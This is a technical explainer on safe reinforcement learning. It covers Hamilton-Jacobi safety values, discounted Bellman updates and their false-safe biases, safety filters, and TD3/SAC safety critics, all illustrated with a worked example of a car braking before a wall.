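# Safe actor-critic methods that maximise safety margins, and when the scale of the safety value matters

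## Background: safety margins, safe sets and actor-critic learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. The score usually adds up over time, as when a racing program collects points for every metre of track. Safety does not add up in this way, because an hour of careful driving does not make up for a crash at the end. One line of research therefore scores the system by its worst moment instead of a sum. The program learns to predict how close the system will come to failure from now on, and to choose actions that make this smallest distance as large as possible.

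The idea comes from control theory, where computing such worst-moment values is called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis. The usual solvers lay a grid over all possible situations, and the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) reports practical uses of this approach on systems of at most six variables. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) showed that a reinforcement learner could approximate the same values from experience in simulated systems of up to 18 variables. Oh, Lidard and colleagues later tested the method with 83 people driving in a racing simulator in *Safety with Agency* (2025). In *λ-Reachability* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues used learned safety values to predict falls and collisions of humanoid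 robots. In *CrossSafe* (2026), Tabbara, Yang and Sibai trained one set of networks on several two-armed robots and found fewer collisions on a robot not used in training.

### States, values, actors and critics

A *state* s describes the situation at one moment, in enough detail to predict what can happen next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed will do. An *action* a is whatever the program does for one time step, such as pressing the brake. A *policy* π is a rule that picks an action in each state, sometimes by drawing at random from a set of probabilities. After each action comes a new state and a number, the *reward* r. The *return* is the total of all rewards from now on, in which a *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, shrinks the later ones:

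G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives two reasons for discounting later rewards. Discounting keeps an endless sum finite, and it favours rewards that come soon. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the run ends at the next step. With steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 then means looking about two seconds ahead, which is short for a vehicle that needs four seconds to stop.

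The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The *Q-function* Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q-values are more convenient for making decisions because a program can take the action with the highest Q-value. To choose actions using V, it would also need to predict which states each action leads to.

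A program could learn these values by finishing many runs and averaging the returns. Most methods do not wait that long. After a single step from s to a next state s′, they nudge the old estimate towards a target that is available at once:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here η is a small step size and r + γV(s′) is the target. Because V(s′) is itself an estimate, this update is an example of *bootstrapping*, which Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* describes as updating estimates partly from other learned estimates, without waiting for the final outcome. Bootstrapping lets the program learn from every step, but an error in V(s′) also carries over to V(s), and from there to the values of earlier states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists this among the persistent difficulties of combining bootstrapping with neural networks.

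Finding the action with the highest Q-value is hard when actions are continuous, as steering angle and brake pressure are. Actor-critic methods avoid this search by training an *actor* that selects actions and a *critic* that estimates how good they are. The actor learns from these estimates to make highly rated actions more likely. The review *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes this division as the basis of many deep reinforcement-learning algorithms. Twin Delayed DDPG (TD3) and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) train a critic that estimates Q, while Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) estimate how much better an action is than the policy's average. In their standard form, all four maximise a sum of rewards.

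### Margins, failure and doom

Working with the worst moment requires a measure of how far a state is from failure. This measure is the *safety margin* g(s), which is positive when the state is acceptable and negative when the system has failed. The *failure set* is the set of states with g(s) < 0. In the racing study by Oh and colleagues, it contains every state in which the car is off the track or touching another vehicle. A designer can combine several requirements into one margin by taking the smallest of their margins. Chen and colleagues did this for a humanoid that had to stay upright and dodge a thrown ball, using three terms: one for balance, one for the distance to the ball and one that drops from +1 to −1 on contact. Many papers, including the humanoid study, use positive values for danger, but here positive always means safe.

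The *safety value* of a state is the largest worst margin that any policy can secure from there:

V(s) = max over policies π of [min over times t ≥ 0 of g(s_t)], starting from s₀ = s

Suppose one drive has margins of 10, 10, −1 and 10 metres, and another has margins of 2, 2, 2 and 2. The first drive crashes, but its margins add up to 29, against 8 for the second, so the sum favours it. Its minimum is −1, against 2 for the second, so the minimum favours the drive without a crash. More generally, Fisac and colleagues called payoffs that add up over time unsuitable for reasoning about safety.

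States with V(s) ≥ 0 form the *safe set*, also called the viability kernel in control theory. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the set of starting states from which a controller can keep the system out of the failure set indefinitely. V is worth computing because the safe set is smaller than the set of states that have not failed yet. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car approaching a traffic jam at speed. Accelerating causes no immediate collision, but it can put the car where no later braking will prevent one. At that point g is still positive because the car has not crashed, but V is already negative. Tabbara and colleagues note that from a state with negative V, the system will eventually fail under any policy.

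For one fixed policy, the same definition applies without the maximum, so the value is the worst margin that policy encounters. Chen and colleagues point out that the sign of this value shows whether the policy stays safe, and its size shows by how much. In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) add that the safe set of a single policy always lies inside the full safe set, because a poor policy can fail from states where a better one would stay safe.

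### A car and a wall

A car drives straight towards a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall, in metres, and its speed v, in metres per second. The margin is the distance, g = d, which would become negative if the car went through the wall. Once a second, the controller chooses between braking at 5 m/s², coasting at constant speed, and accelerating at 2 m/s². A car that has braked to a halt stays where it is.

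The safety value has an exact formula here. Full braking from speed v takes v²/(2 × 5) = v²/10 metres, no other policy stops the car sooner, and the car is closest to the wall at the point where it stops. Hence

V = d − v²/10

and the safe set contains every state with d ≥ v²/10. The car needs 10 m of road at 10 m/s and 40 m at 20 m/s. The set-up is a variant of the double integrator, a particle moving along a line, which *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) uses as a benchmark because its safe states have an exact solution against which one can check a learned value.

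Now put the car 22 m from the wall at 10 m/s. Its safety value is 22 − 10 = 12 m. To find Q for each action, let the car take that action for one second and then brake as hard as it can. The distance it covers in that second is the average of its speeds at the start and the end. What remains, less the new stopping distance, is the value of the next state. (Strictly, Q is the smaller of this number and the present margin of 22 m, but 22 is never the smaller one here.)

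| Action | Speed after 1 s | Distance covered | Distance left | Stopping distance | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 5 m/s | 7.5 m | 14.5 m | 2.5 m | 12 m |
| Coast | 10 m/s | 10 m | 12 m | 10 m | 2 m |
| Accelerate | 12 m/s | 11 m | 11 m | 14.4 m | −3.4 m |

Braking keeps the full 12 m margin because V is the highest of the Q-values and braking is the best action. Coasting for a second uses up 10 m of the margin, but the car can still stop 2 m short of the wall. After accelerating, the car needs 14.4 m to stop and has only 11 m left, so even with full braking it hits the wall at about 5.8 m/s.

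The column of remaining distances shows that the present margin is a poor guide to whether a car can still stop. One second later, the coasting car is 12 m from the wall and the accelerating car is 11 m away. A controller that used only distance would treat them almost identically, although only the coasting car can still stop.

The worst margin depends on the policy as well as the position. A timid driver who never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs v²/5 metres to stop, which is 20 m at 10 m/s. From 22 m away, the driver stops with 2 m to spare. From 15 m, the driver crashes with a worst margin of −5 m, while full braking would have left 5 m of road.

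### The alternative: a budget for expected cost

Most research on safe reinforcement learning sets the problem up differently, as a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP). Besides the reward, each step carries a cost, for instance 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The aim is to maximise the expected total reward J_r(π) while keeping the expected total cost J_c(π) at or below a budget b. The usual solution method folds both into a single quantity,

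J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − b)

where the *Lagrange multiplier* λ ≥ 0 is a weight on the constraint. Training raises λ while the policy overspends and lowers it when the policy has room to spare.

A limit on expected cost can still allow rare crashes. If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the trip, a policy that crashes on one trip in 200 has an expected cost of 0.005, which is half of a budget of 0.01 per trip. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, object that such formulations "can still permit rare but catastrophic failures", and Rao and colleagues likewise conclude that a bound on expected cumulative cost gives only probabilistic safety. Limiting the average makes sense for wear, fuel or the occasional scuffed tyre, but probably not for collisions with people.

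Oh, Nguyen and colleagues describe their requirement of never failing as a limiting case of the CMDP, with a budget of zero. If costs are never negative, an expected cost of zero rules out every failure with a nonzero probability. But expected cost gives the learner less information than the safety margin does. In the car example, braking and coasting both have an expected crash cost of zero when full braking follows, so a critic that estimates cost gives them the same value. A critic that estimates the worst margin gives them values 10 m apart, which shows the danger growing while there is still time to act on it.

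Chance also complicates the margin approach, because the definition of V above assumes that an action has one definite result. If the road may be icy, a manoeuvre might end 10 m clear of the wall nine times in ten and 5 m inside it otherwise. Its average worst margin is then 8.5 m, which looks safe even though one attempt in ten ends in a crash. Rao and colleagues guard against part of this problem by including an adversary that picks the most harmful disturbance the system might meet, which makes the system behave more cautiously.

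### Two uses for a safety critic

A *safety critic* is a network trained to estimate Q(s,a) as the worst future margin instead of an expected return. The definition of V does not specify how to train this network. The ordinary discount also needs to change, because it shrinks the later terms of a sum, and the worst margin is a minimum. For now, we assume that the critic's estimates are correct.

The critic can then train an actor solely to maximise safety. The actor must find the action with the highest Q, which for the car is braking. On its own, this actor would be useless for driving because, as Hsu and colleagues note, a robot can typically stay safe by remaining at rest for ever. Engineers therefore often keep the margin-maximising actor in reserve and let a separate policy or a human drive.

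The critic can also be used to decide when the reserve takes over. A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would make failure unavoidable. In its *least-restrictive* form, the filter passes every action with Q(s,a) ≥ 0 and otherwise switches to the safest one. The car's filter therefore allows coasting, although braking would be safer, and overrides acceleration. The filter has to test the action as well as the state. The conventional filter that Oh and colleagues used for comparison in their racing study intervenes only once V of the current state has fallen to zero, which works if the controller checks often enough. With one check a second, that filter would let the car accelerate at a V of 12 m, and failure would be unavoidable by the next check.

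The actor compares Q-values with one another, while the filter compares each of them with zero. If an error added 5 m to all three Q-values, braking would still have the highest, but the filter would allow acceleration because its Q-value would rise from −3.4 m to 1.6 m.

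## The Bellman equation for the worst future margin, and what discounting does to it

A safety critic learns from single steps, so it needs a *Bellman equation*, which relates the value of one state to the value of the next. For a sum of rewards, the right-hand side of this equation is the bootstrapping target r + γV(s′). The worst future margin has a Bellman equation too, but a learner that starts from arbitrary estimates can converge to a wrong solution. Discounting removes the wrong solutions, but it also changes the values, and some forms of discounting make states look safe when failure is unavoidable.

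### From the definition to an update

The smallest margin of a whole run is either the present margin or the smallest margin from the next step onwards, whichever is lower. The present margin is the same whatever the system does next, so the choice of action affects only the later part. Hence

V(s) = min{g(s), max over a of V(s′)}

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The same reasoning gives Q(s,a) = min{g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)} for the safety critic. For the car 22 m from the wall at 10 m/s, the three possible next states have values of 12, 2 and −3.4 m, so V = min{22, 12} = 12 m, as before.

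A solver can find V by starting from V = g everywhere and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass accounts for one more future step. For the state that the car reaches by accelerating, 11 m from the wall at 12 m/s, the estimate starts at 11 m and falls to 1.5, then −3, then −3.4 m, where it stays.

Other starting points can fail because the minimum can lower an estimate, but nothing in the equation raises it again. Suppose that every margin is above −50 m and that the current estimate is −50 m in every state. Then min{g(s), −50} is −50 everywhere, and the update changes nothing. Any constant below the smallest margin also solves the equation. The same problem can occur in a single state. If a car is stopped 12 m from the wall with its brakes on, its next state is the same as its current one, so the equation becomes V = min{12, V}, which every number up to 12 satisfies.

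Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) point out these constant solutions in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*. They also ran the undiscounted update on a double integrator from an initial estimate of zero, and it failed to converge. This is expected, because the update can never raise an estimate of zero to a positive margin.

All the wrong solutions are too low. If W is any solution and the system always chooses the action with the highest W(s′), then W never decreases along the path and the margin never drops below W, because W(s) = min{g(s), max W(s′)}. The worst margin under this policy is therefore at least W(s), and so is the true V(s). A filter that relied on a wrong solution would be too cautious, and with a constant of −50 it would override every action.

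The update lacks the contraction property, which would bring any two estimates closer by a fixed factor at each pass and so allow only one solution. Here, estimates of −50 m and −60 m stay 10 m apart forever.

### Treating every step as a possible last one

Fisac and colleagues obtained a contraction by mixing the present margin into the update. In the form that Hsu and colleagues restate, the equation becomes

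V(s) = (1 − γ)g(s) + γ min{g(s), max over a of V(s′)}

As with a sum of rewards, 1 − γ acts as the probability that the episode ends immediately. If it ends, only the present margin counts; otherwise, the undiscounted equation applies.

This update is a contraction. If two estimates differ by at most D in every state, their best next values also differ by at most D. Capping both at the same g(s) cannot widen the gap, and the shared term (1 − γ)g(s) cancels. Multiplying by γ leaves a difference of at most γD, so repeated updates converge to the same solution from any start. For the halted car with γ = 0.8, they correct an estimate of −5 m, which moves to −1.6, then 1.1, then 3.3, and converges to 12 m.

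The solution of this equation is never below the true V. Substituting the true V into the right-hand side gives (1 − γ)g + γV, which is at least V because the present margin is never smaller than the worst one. Raising the values on the right never lowers the result, so further updates keep the estimate at or above V. The same argument shows that a smaller γ gives a higher value. At γ = 0 the value is g, so every state that has not yet failed looks safe.

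Discounting can make a safety filter treat an unsafe state as safe. Under full braking from 11 m at 12 m/s, the successive margins are 11, 1.5, −3 and −3.4 m. Because the margin only falls, the discounted value is the average of these margins, weighted by the chance that the episode ends at each one. With γ = 0.8, the weights are 0.2, 0.16, 0.128 and, for the final position, the remaining 0.512. The average is +0.32 m, so a car that is certain to crash counts as safe. The value is −1.49 m at γ = 0.9 and −3.20 m at γ = 0.99. The sign changes at about γ = 0.82.

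A filter that tests actions needs a higher γ still. It judges the acceleration one step earlier, while the car still has 22 m of road, and the discount mixes that comfortable margin into Q:

| Action from 22 m at 10 m/s | True Q | γ = 0.8 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 12 m | 14.4 m | 13.2 m | 12.1 m |
| Coast | 2 m | 7.9 m | 5.1 m | 2.3 m |
| Accelerate | −3.4 m | 4.7 m | 0.9 m | −3.0 m |

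At γ = 0.9, the critic correctly rates the state after acceleration as unsafe, yet the filter lets the car accelerate into it. The Q-value for acceleration turns negative only when γ is above about 0.92. An actor that picks the action with the highest Q-value would brake in all three columns, but it can still choose the less safe option in other cases, because discounting can also reverse the order of two options. With γ = 0.8, a path with margins of 10 m, 10 m and then 1 m forever scores 4.2 m, while a path with a steady margin of 2 m scores only 2 m, even though its worst margin is 1 m larger.

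The discount applies at every step, so running the controller at a higher rate without raising γ shortens its horizon in seconds. At ten steps a second, γ = 0.99 gives about the same horizon as γ = 0.9 does at one step a second.

### Multiplying the margins by the discount

A more obvious way to discount is to shrink each future margin directly:

V(s) = min{g(s), γ max over a of V(s′)}

A margin t steps ahead is now multiplied by γᵗ. This update contracts for the same reason as the last one. It also keeps the sign of the value correct, because multiplying a margin by a positive number doesn't change its sign. For the doomed car at γ = 0.8, the margins of 11, 1.5, −3 and −3.4 m become 11, 1.2, −1.92 and −1.74 m. The value is the smallest of these, −1.92 m, which correctly indicates a crash but understates its depth. It comes from the −3 m margin, not from the car's worst margin of −3.4 m.

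Discounting distorts the values of safe states more. Full braking from 22 m at 10 m/s stops the car 12 m from the wall, where it stays. Discounting multiplies this margin by ever higher powers of 0.8, which shrinks it towards zero, so the value of the state is 0 instead of 12 m. The same happens for any γ below 1 in every state from which the car can avoid the wall indefinitely. With discounting, braking and coasting both have a Q-value of 0, while acceleration has a Q-value of −1.54 m. The critic still separates safe actions from unsafe ones, but it no longer ranks the safe actions by how much room they leave. A binary safety critic has the same limitation because it predicts only whether failure will follow.

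Akametalu and colleagues explain what goes wrong with signed margins. A discount should make distant events matter less, and in a minimum a term matters less when it gets larger. Multiplying a positive margin by γ makes it smaller, so distant safe moments come to dominate the result. The discount has its intended effect only on numbers that are never positive. They therefore choose an upper bound L on the margin, subtract it before discounting and add it back afterwards:

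V(s) = max over policies of [L + min over t of γᵗ(g(s_t) − L)]

Every shifted margin g − L is zero or negative, and discounting moves distant ones towards zero, as it should. But adding L back raises the whole value, and the false-safe bias returns. If the car is never more than 22 m from the wall, we can set L = 22. The doomed car then has a value of +5.6 m at γ = 0.8, a larger error than under Fisac and colleagues' update.

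| Update | Doomed car, true V = −3.4 m (γ = 0.8, 0.9, 0.99) | Safe car, true V = 12 m (γ = 0.8, 0.9, 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible last step | 0.32, −1.49, −3.20 | 14.4, 13.2, 12.1 |
| Margins multiplied by γᵗ | −1.92, −2.48, −3.30 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Margins shifted by L = 22, then multiplied | 5.6, 1.75, −2.65 | 15.6, 13.9, 12.2 |

Akametalu and colleagues compensate for the bias by raising the filter's threshold. If the system always makes its closest approach to failure within T steps, every doomed state has a shifted value of at most L(1 − γᵀ), so a filter can require a value above that bound instead of above zero. A car that never exceeds 15 m/s can stop within three steps, which gives a threshold of 10.7 m at γ = 0.8. The doomed car, at 5.6 m, fails and the safe car, at 15.6 m, passes. But the state that the car reaches after coasting for a second has a value of 8.0 m and also fails,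 although the car could still stop 2 m short of the wall. The stricter threshold replaces false-safe errors with needless interventions, and it requires a bound on T that a designer may not have for a complicated robot.

On the double integrator, the two thresholds bracketed the boundary of the exact safe set, more tightly when the discount was weaker. Because the discounted update is a contraction, the solver could also start from zero and come within 0.0003 of the solution it had found from the usual start, which was not possible with the undiscounted update.

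### Why the reach-avoid version is cautious

The direction of the bias depends on what an early end to the episode means. Hsu and colleagues studied *reach-avoid* problems, in which a system must arrive in a target set without failing on the way. They describe the target by a second margin ℓ(s), which (with signs converted) is positive inside the target and negative outside. The undiscounted equation is

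V(s) = min{g(s), max{ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′)}}

The inner maximum takes the better of finishing now, which scores ℓ(s), and continuing. The outer minimum caps the result at the current safety margin, so reaching the target later cannot make up for a failure on the way. V is non-negative exactly when the system can reach the target safely.

Adding a chance of 1 − γ that the episode ends gives

V(s) = (1 − γ) min{ℓ(s), g(s)} + γ min{g(s), max{ℓ(s), max over a of V(s′)}}

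Discounting treats the problem as if it might end early. In a pure safety problem, this makes the system look safer than it is, because it ignores any danger after that point. In a reach-avoid problem, discounting lowers the value instead, because a system that has not arrived when the problem ends has missed its target. The value of ending immediately, min{ℓ, g}, is never above the true value, because finishing at once is only one of the system's options.

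Suppose the car must slow to 2 m/s before it hits the wall, with ℓ = 2 − v and 1 m/s treated as equivalent to 1 m. From 22 m at 10 m/s, full braking brings the speed to 5 and then 0 m/s, so the car succeeds and the true value is 2. The discounted value is +0.55 at γ = 0.9 but −0.8 at γ = 0.8, where the negative sign wrongly indicates failure. In the pure safety problem, discounting caused the opposite error by making a crash look safe.

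Hsu and colleagues prove that the apparent success set for any γ lies inside the true one and grows as γ rises. It approaches the true set as γ tends to 1, provided the true set has an interior and the value is not flat along its boundary. They state that the earlier safety-only version lacks this guarantee. The proof covers only exact solutions. Neural networks add errors, so a learned critic can still predict success where its policy fails. When they trained networks by Q-learning, the false-success rate, which measures how often the network predicts success and its policy then fails, was 6.6% and 7.9% for two simulated cars with different turning rates, and 20% for a simulated lunar lander with six state variables.

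### Raising γ during training

These biases are reasons to use a γ very close to 1, but a learner that starts with such a γ improves slowly. With γ = 0.8, the bound on the error halves in about three full updates. With γ = 0.99 this takes 69 updates, and with γ = 0.9999 nearly 7,000. A higher γ also makes each update depend more on the learner's current value estimates. At γ = 0.8, the measured margin g(s) makes up at least a fifth of each target, but at γ = 0.99 it may make up only a hundredth.

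A small training error is also weaker evidence of an accurate estimate when γ is high. Akametalu and colleagues cite a standard result for contractions: if one more update would change an estimate by at most ε, the estimate lies within ε/(1 − γ) of the exact solution. If ε is 0.1 m, the estimate is guaranteed to be within 0.5 m at γ = 0.8 but only within 10 m at γ = 0.99, which is too loose to help a driver with 12 m to spare. These are worst-case bounds, and training may do much better.

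The usual compromise is to start with a low γ and raise it during training. Hsu and colleagues started at 0.8 and halved the distance to 1 after every twentieth of the training run, up to a limit of 0.999999. On this schedule, γ passes 0.99 a quarter of the way through. They report that when they started at about 0.99, convergence became extremely slow and the network failed to learn the values well. A high γ from the start can sometimes work, though, since they held it at 0.9999 throughout one set of experiments with a particle moving in a plane.

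Gradual raising works because each solution is a good starting point for the next, slightly harder problem. This is valid because the contraction property makes the final answer independent of the starting point. Akametalu and colleagues also started from an old solution when the system itself changed. They made the evader more agile in a pursuit game on a grid of 80 × 80 × 80 points, and restarting from the old solution cut the computing time from 417 to 309 seconds.

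If a schedule that raises γ toward 1 stops early, an exact reach-avoid solution rejects some states that could succeed. An exact safety-only solution instead accepts some states that are bound to fail, so its sign is unsuitable for a filter until γ is close enough to 1. Multi-step targets also reduce the reliance on estimates, because they include several observed margins before the estimated value.

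### Keeping the zero boundary exact

Two papers from Delft University of Technology take a different approach, in which discounting may change the size of the value but its sign must stay exact for every γ. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) build on a value function that Jason Choi and colleagues introduced in 2021. In the notation used here, their update for safety problems is V = min{g, γ max V(s′)}, except that it also checks the margin between decisions to catch brief failures. In their experiments, each update covers 0.1 seconds and checks the margin every 0.01 seconds.

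They prove that the update is a contraction and that its solution has the correct sign. In an endless run, unsafe states therefore have negative values and all safe states have a value of exactly zero, as in the car example. They also define a version with a fixed time limit, which takes the remaining time as an extra input. Safe values in this version stay positive but small. For example, the safe car's 12 m would become 0.42 m over 15 steps at γ = 0.8.

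El-Hajj and colleagues trained neural networks with γ ≈ 0.951 and compared them with solutions computed on grids. On a double integrator that had to reach a target, the learned values closely matched the grid solution. The system can reach the target from everywhere, so this test had no boundary to check. A more informative test used a car that moves at constant speed, can only steer, and has to avoid a circular region. The learned values differed in size from the undiscounted solution, as expected, but the zero contours lined up well in a plot.

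This is limited support for the theory, because the exact solution is flat at zero across the whole safe set, so very small errors can change where a network's output crosses zero. A count of misclassified states would be stronger evidence, but El-Hajj and colleagues do not give one. They leave open whether training converges. The exact update brings estimates closer together, but fitting a network after each update may undo this. They also computed the training targets from a known model of the motion, which is easier than learning from experience alone.

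Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, give up the minimum altogether and return to a sum. Adapted to safety, their update is

V(s) = h(s) + γ max over a of V(s′)

where h(s) is zero outside the failure set and negative inside it. Good moments earn nothing, so they cannot make up for a crash as they could in a sum of margins. The total is negative if the system must eventually fail and zero if it can stay safe. Since this is an ordinary discounted return, standard reinforcement-learning algorithms can learn it without modification.

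The total penalty has little to do with the worst margin. If the penalty each second is the car's depth inside the wall, the doomed car scores −10.6 at γ = 0.8, because it keeps receiving penalties after it has stopped. Safe actions all score zero, as they do with a critic that estimates expected crash cost.

Solanki and colleagues first checked the formulation on a double integrator by computing the new value and the classical one on the same 501 × 501 grid. The region where the new value is negative matched the classical set of states from which the system can reach the target. The new value is zero everywhere outside that region, which makes the zero level "numerically degenerate", so they could not use it to draw the boundary and overlaid the contour from the classical solution instead.

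In the second stage, Solanki and colleagues trained a network and compared it with a grid solution at γ ≈ 0.951. The largest error was about 0.10 and the average about 0.02. Such errors may be harmless where the value is strongly negative, but in the safe set the correct value is exactly zero, so any negative error makes a safe state look unsafe. Near the boundary, an equally small positive error makes an unsafe state look safe. A filter could tolerate these errors by placing its threshold slightly below zero, but it would then accept states from which failure is far off or slight, since their exact values are also close to zero. Solanki and colleagues then trained networks for integrators with four and six state variables. The training errors fell there as well, but they don't report comparing those networks with a grid solution.

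## Training an actor to maximise the margin with TD3 and SAC

The discounted safety equation takes a maximum over every next action, and a program cannot try them all when actions are continuous. In TD3 and SAC, the critic's target therefore uses the value of the action the actor proposes instead of the maximum. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) use SAC for this reason in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, where the filter takes written constraints, such as an instruction to avoid a wine bottle.

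### One training step

Both algorithms keep a *replay buffer* of past transitions, each consisting of a state s, the action a, the margin g(s) and the next state s′. Any controller can supply this data, because the target uses the action that the current actor would take at s′ rather than the action the system took there. For CrossSafe, the filter for two-armed robots, Tabbara and colleagues first recorded 500 runs of an ordinary controller that ignored the obstacle. They then alternated between 1,024 training steps and three new runs.

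Suppose the buffer contains the car coasting for a second from 22 m at 10 m/s, which leaves it 12 m from the wall at the same speed. The actor proposes full braking there, and the critic rates that at 1.5 m, slightly below the true 2 m. With γ = 0.99, the target for coasting is

y = 0.01 × 22 + 0.99 × min{22, 1.5} ≈ 1.7 m

If the critic currently rates coasting at 4 m, the training step lowers its estimate towards 1.7 m.

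The target also depends on how good the actor is, so the critic's estimates rise as the actor improves. If the actor coasted again at 12 m, even full braking afterwards would leave the car 8 m inside the wall, and the target would be about −7.7 m. The critic would then rate the first second of coasting as unsafe, although a better actor could still stop in time.

To improve the actor, training follows the slope of the critic's estimate with respect to the action. If the car can choose any acceleration a between −5 and 2 m/s², its value from 22 m at 10 m/s is

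Q(a) = 12 − a/2 − (10 + a)²/10

The slope at a = 0 is −2.5, so braking slightly harder gains about 2.5 m of margin for each extra m/s². The training step changes the actor's weights so that it outputs a lower acceleration in this state. The slope is still negative at a = −5, and repeated steps lead to full braking.

The slope of the Q-value with respect to the action is sometimes zero. If the car is already reversing away from the wall, its closest point to the wall is its current position, so every action that keeps it moving away has the same Q-value. The critic then provides no gradient for updating the actor. This doesn't reduce safety, but it makes the actor's choice among those actions arbitrary.

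In the pseudocode below, an asterisk marks each line that differs from ordinary TD3. The published safety methods in this section build mainly on SAC, but the same target can be used directly in TD3.

```
Create an actor π, critics Q1 and Q2, and slow copies π′, Q1′, Q2′
Repeat:
    take action a = π(s) + exploration noise; observe s′
 *  store (s, a, g(s), s′, g(s′))                [TD3: (s, a, r, s′)]
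    draw a batch of stored transitions
    a′ = π′(s′) + small clipped noise
    q = min{Q1′(s′, a′), Q2′(s′, a′)}
 *  if the run ended in failure at s′, q = g(s′) [TD3: q = 0]
 *  y = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min{g(s), q}            [TD3: y = r + γq]
    change Q1 and Q2 to reduce (Q1(s, a) − y)² + (Q2(s, a) − y)²
    on every second pass:
        change π to increase Q1(s, π(s))
        move π′, Q1′ and Q2′ a little towards π, Q1 and Q2
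 *  at set intervals, raise γ towards 1          [TD3: γ is fixed]
```

The slow copies keep the target steady while the critics learn. Without them, every change to a critic would immediately change the target it is trained to match.

The line about failure is easy to overlook when adapting existing code. Ordinary TD3 sets the value after the end of a run to zero because no more rewards will come, but a worst margin of zero means that the car only just avoided the wall. If a run ended 3 m inside the wall and the code still used q = 0, the target for the last action would be slightly positive, so the crash would count as safe.

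Unlike studies that raise γ, Tabbara and colleagues kept it at 0.9 with a controller that made 25 decisions a second, which gives an average horizon of ten steps, or 0.4 seconds. Their filter reduced the share of runs with a collision from 64.1% to 39.8% on the robots used in training, and to 49.8% on robots left out of training. The short horizon may explain some of the remaining collisions, since a low γ makes dangerous states look safer than they are.

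### Twin critics, delayed updates and smoothing

Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger introduced TD3 in 2018 to reduce a systematic overestimation in actor-critic learning. A critic overestimates the value of some actions and underestimates others. Training moves the actor towards the highest estimates, so the actor tends to settle on actions that the critic overrates. Bootstrapping then carries the inflated values back to earlier states. This leads to disappointing performance when the critic estimates rewards and to false-safe errors when it estimates safety margins.

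TD3 trains two critics from different random starting weights and uses the smaller of their estimates in the target. If each critic is right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 m, the smaller estimate is on average 0.56 m too low. This offsets some of the overestimation, but the smaller estimate can still be too high in a particular state, since both critics would be too high one time in four. Real critics share their training data, so their errors are rarely independent. In CrossSafe, the two critics also share the network that encodes the scene, so if that network fails to encode an obstacle, both critics will probably miss it.

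TD3 uses the smaller of its two critics' estimates, which is cautious only if larger values mean safer. If the critics estimate danger or cost instead, the larger estimate is the cautious one. For example, if two critics estimate an action's clearance at 1.5 m and 2.5 m, reversing the sign gives −1.5 and −2.5. TD3's unmodified minimum then selects −2.5, which corresponds to the more optimistic estimate of 2.5 m.

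TD3 also updates the actor less often than the critics, usually once for every two critic updates. The extra critic updates can correct some of the critics' errors before the actor changes again. Without this delay, the actor may adapt to a temporary error, and the critics must then evaluate a policy that has already changed.

When computing the target, TD3 adds a small amount of clipped random noise to the proposed action, so that the critic gives nearby actions similar values. Without this smoothing, a neural network can assign a very high value to one exact action and much lower values to nearby ones, which is implausible for a physical system. In the car example, the noise makes the target more conservative. The car cannot brake harder than 5 m/s², so noise can only weaken full braking and lower the target. From 12 m at 10 m/s, full braking has a value of 2 m, while braking at 4 m/s²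 for the first second has a value of 0.4 m.

### SAC and the entropy bonus

SAC's actor outputs a probability distribution from which the program draws an action. To keep the actor exploring, SAC rewards it for *entropy*, a measure of how spread out this distribution is. The *temperature* α sets the size of the bonus, and the actor is trained to maximise the average of

Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability, or probability density, of action a. An unlikely action has a large −log π, so a spread-out policy earns more.

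The temperature α must suit the units of the margin. In the ideal SAC policy, the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q/α). For the car 22 m from the wall, with Q-values of 12, 2 and −3.4 m, a temperature of 5 m gives braking a probability of 85%, coasting 11% and acceleration 4%. Lowering the temperature to 2 m raises the probability of braking to over 99%. If an engineer recorded the margin in centimetres and left α at 5, the actor would brake almost every time and explore very little.

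Ordinary SAC includes the bonus in the critic's target as well:

y = r + γ[min{Q1′, Q2′} − α log π(a′|s′)]

This makes sense for a sum of rewards, because the bonus is simply one more reward. In a safety target it would change the meaning of the value. Suppose every future step added a bonus b to the estimate inside the minimum. Without discounting, the equation V(s) = min{g(s), V(s′) + b} has the solution

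V(s) = min over t of [g(s_t) + tb]

so a margin t steps ahead counts as tb metres better than it is. With b = 0.1 m, a collision 0.5 m deep and ten steps away would appear as a clearance of 0.5 m. For continuous actions, the entropy can also be negative, in which case the estimate would be too low.

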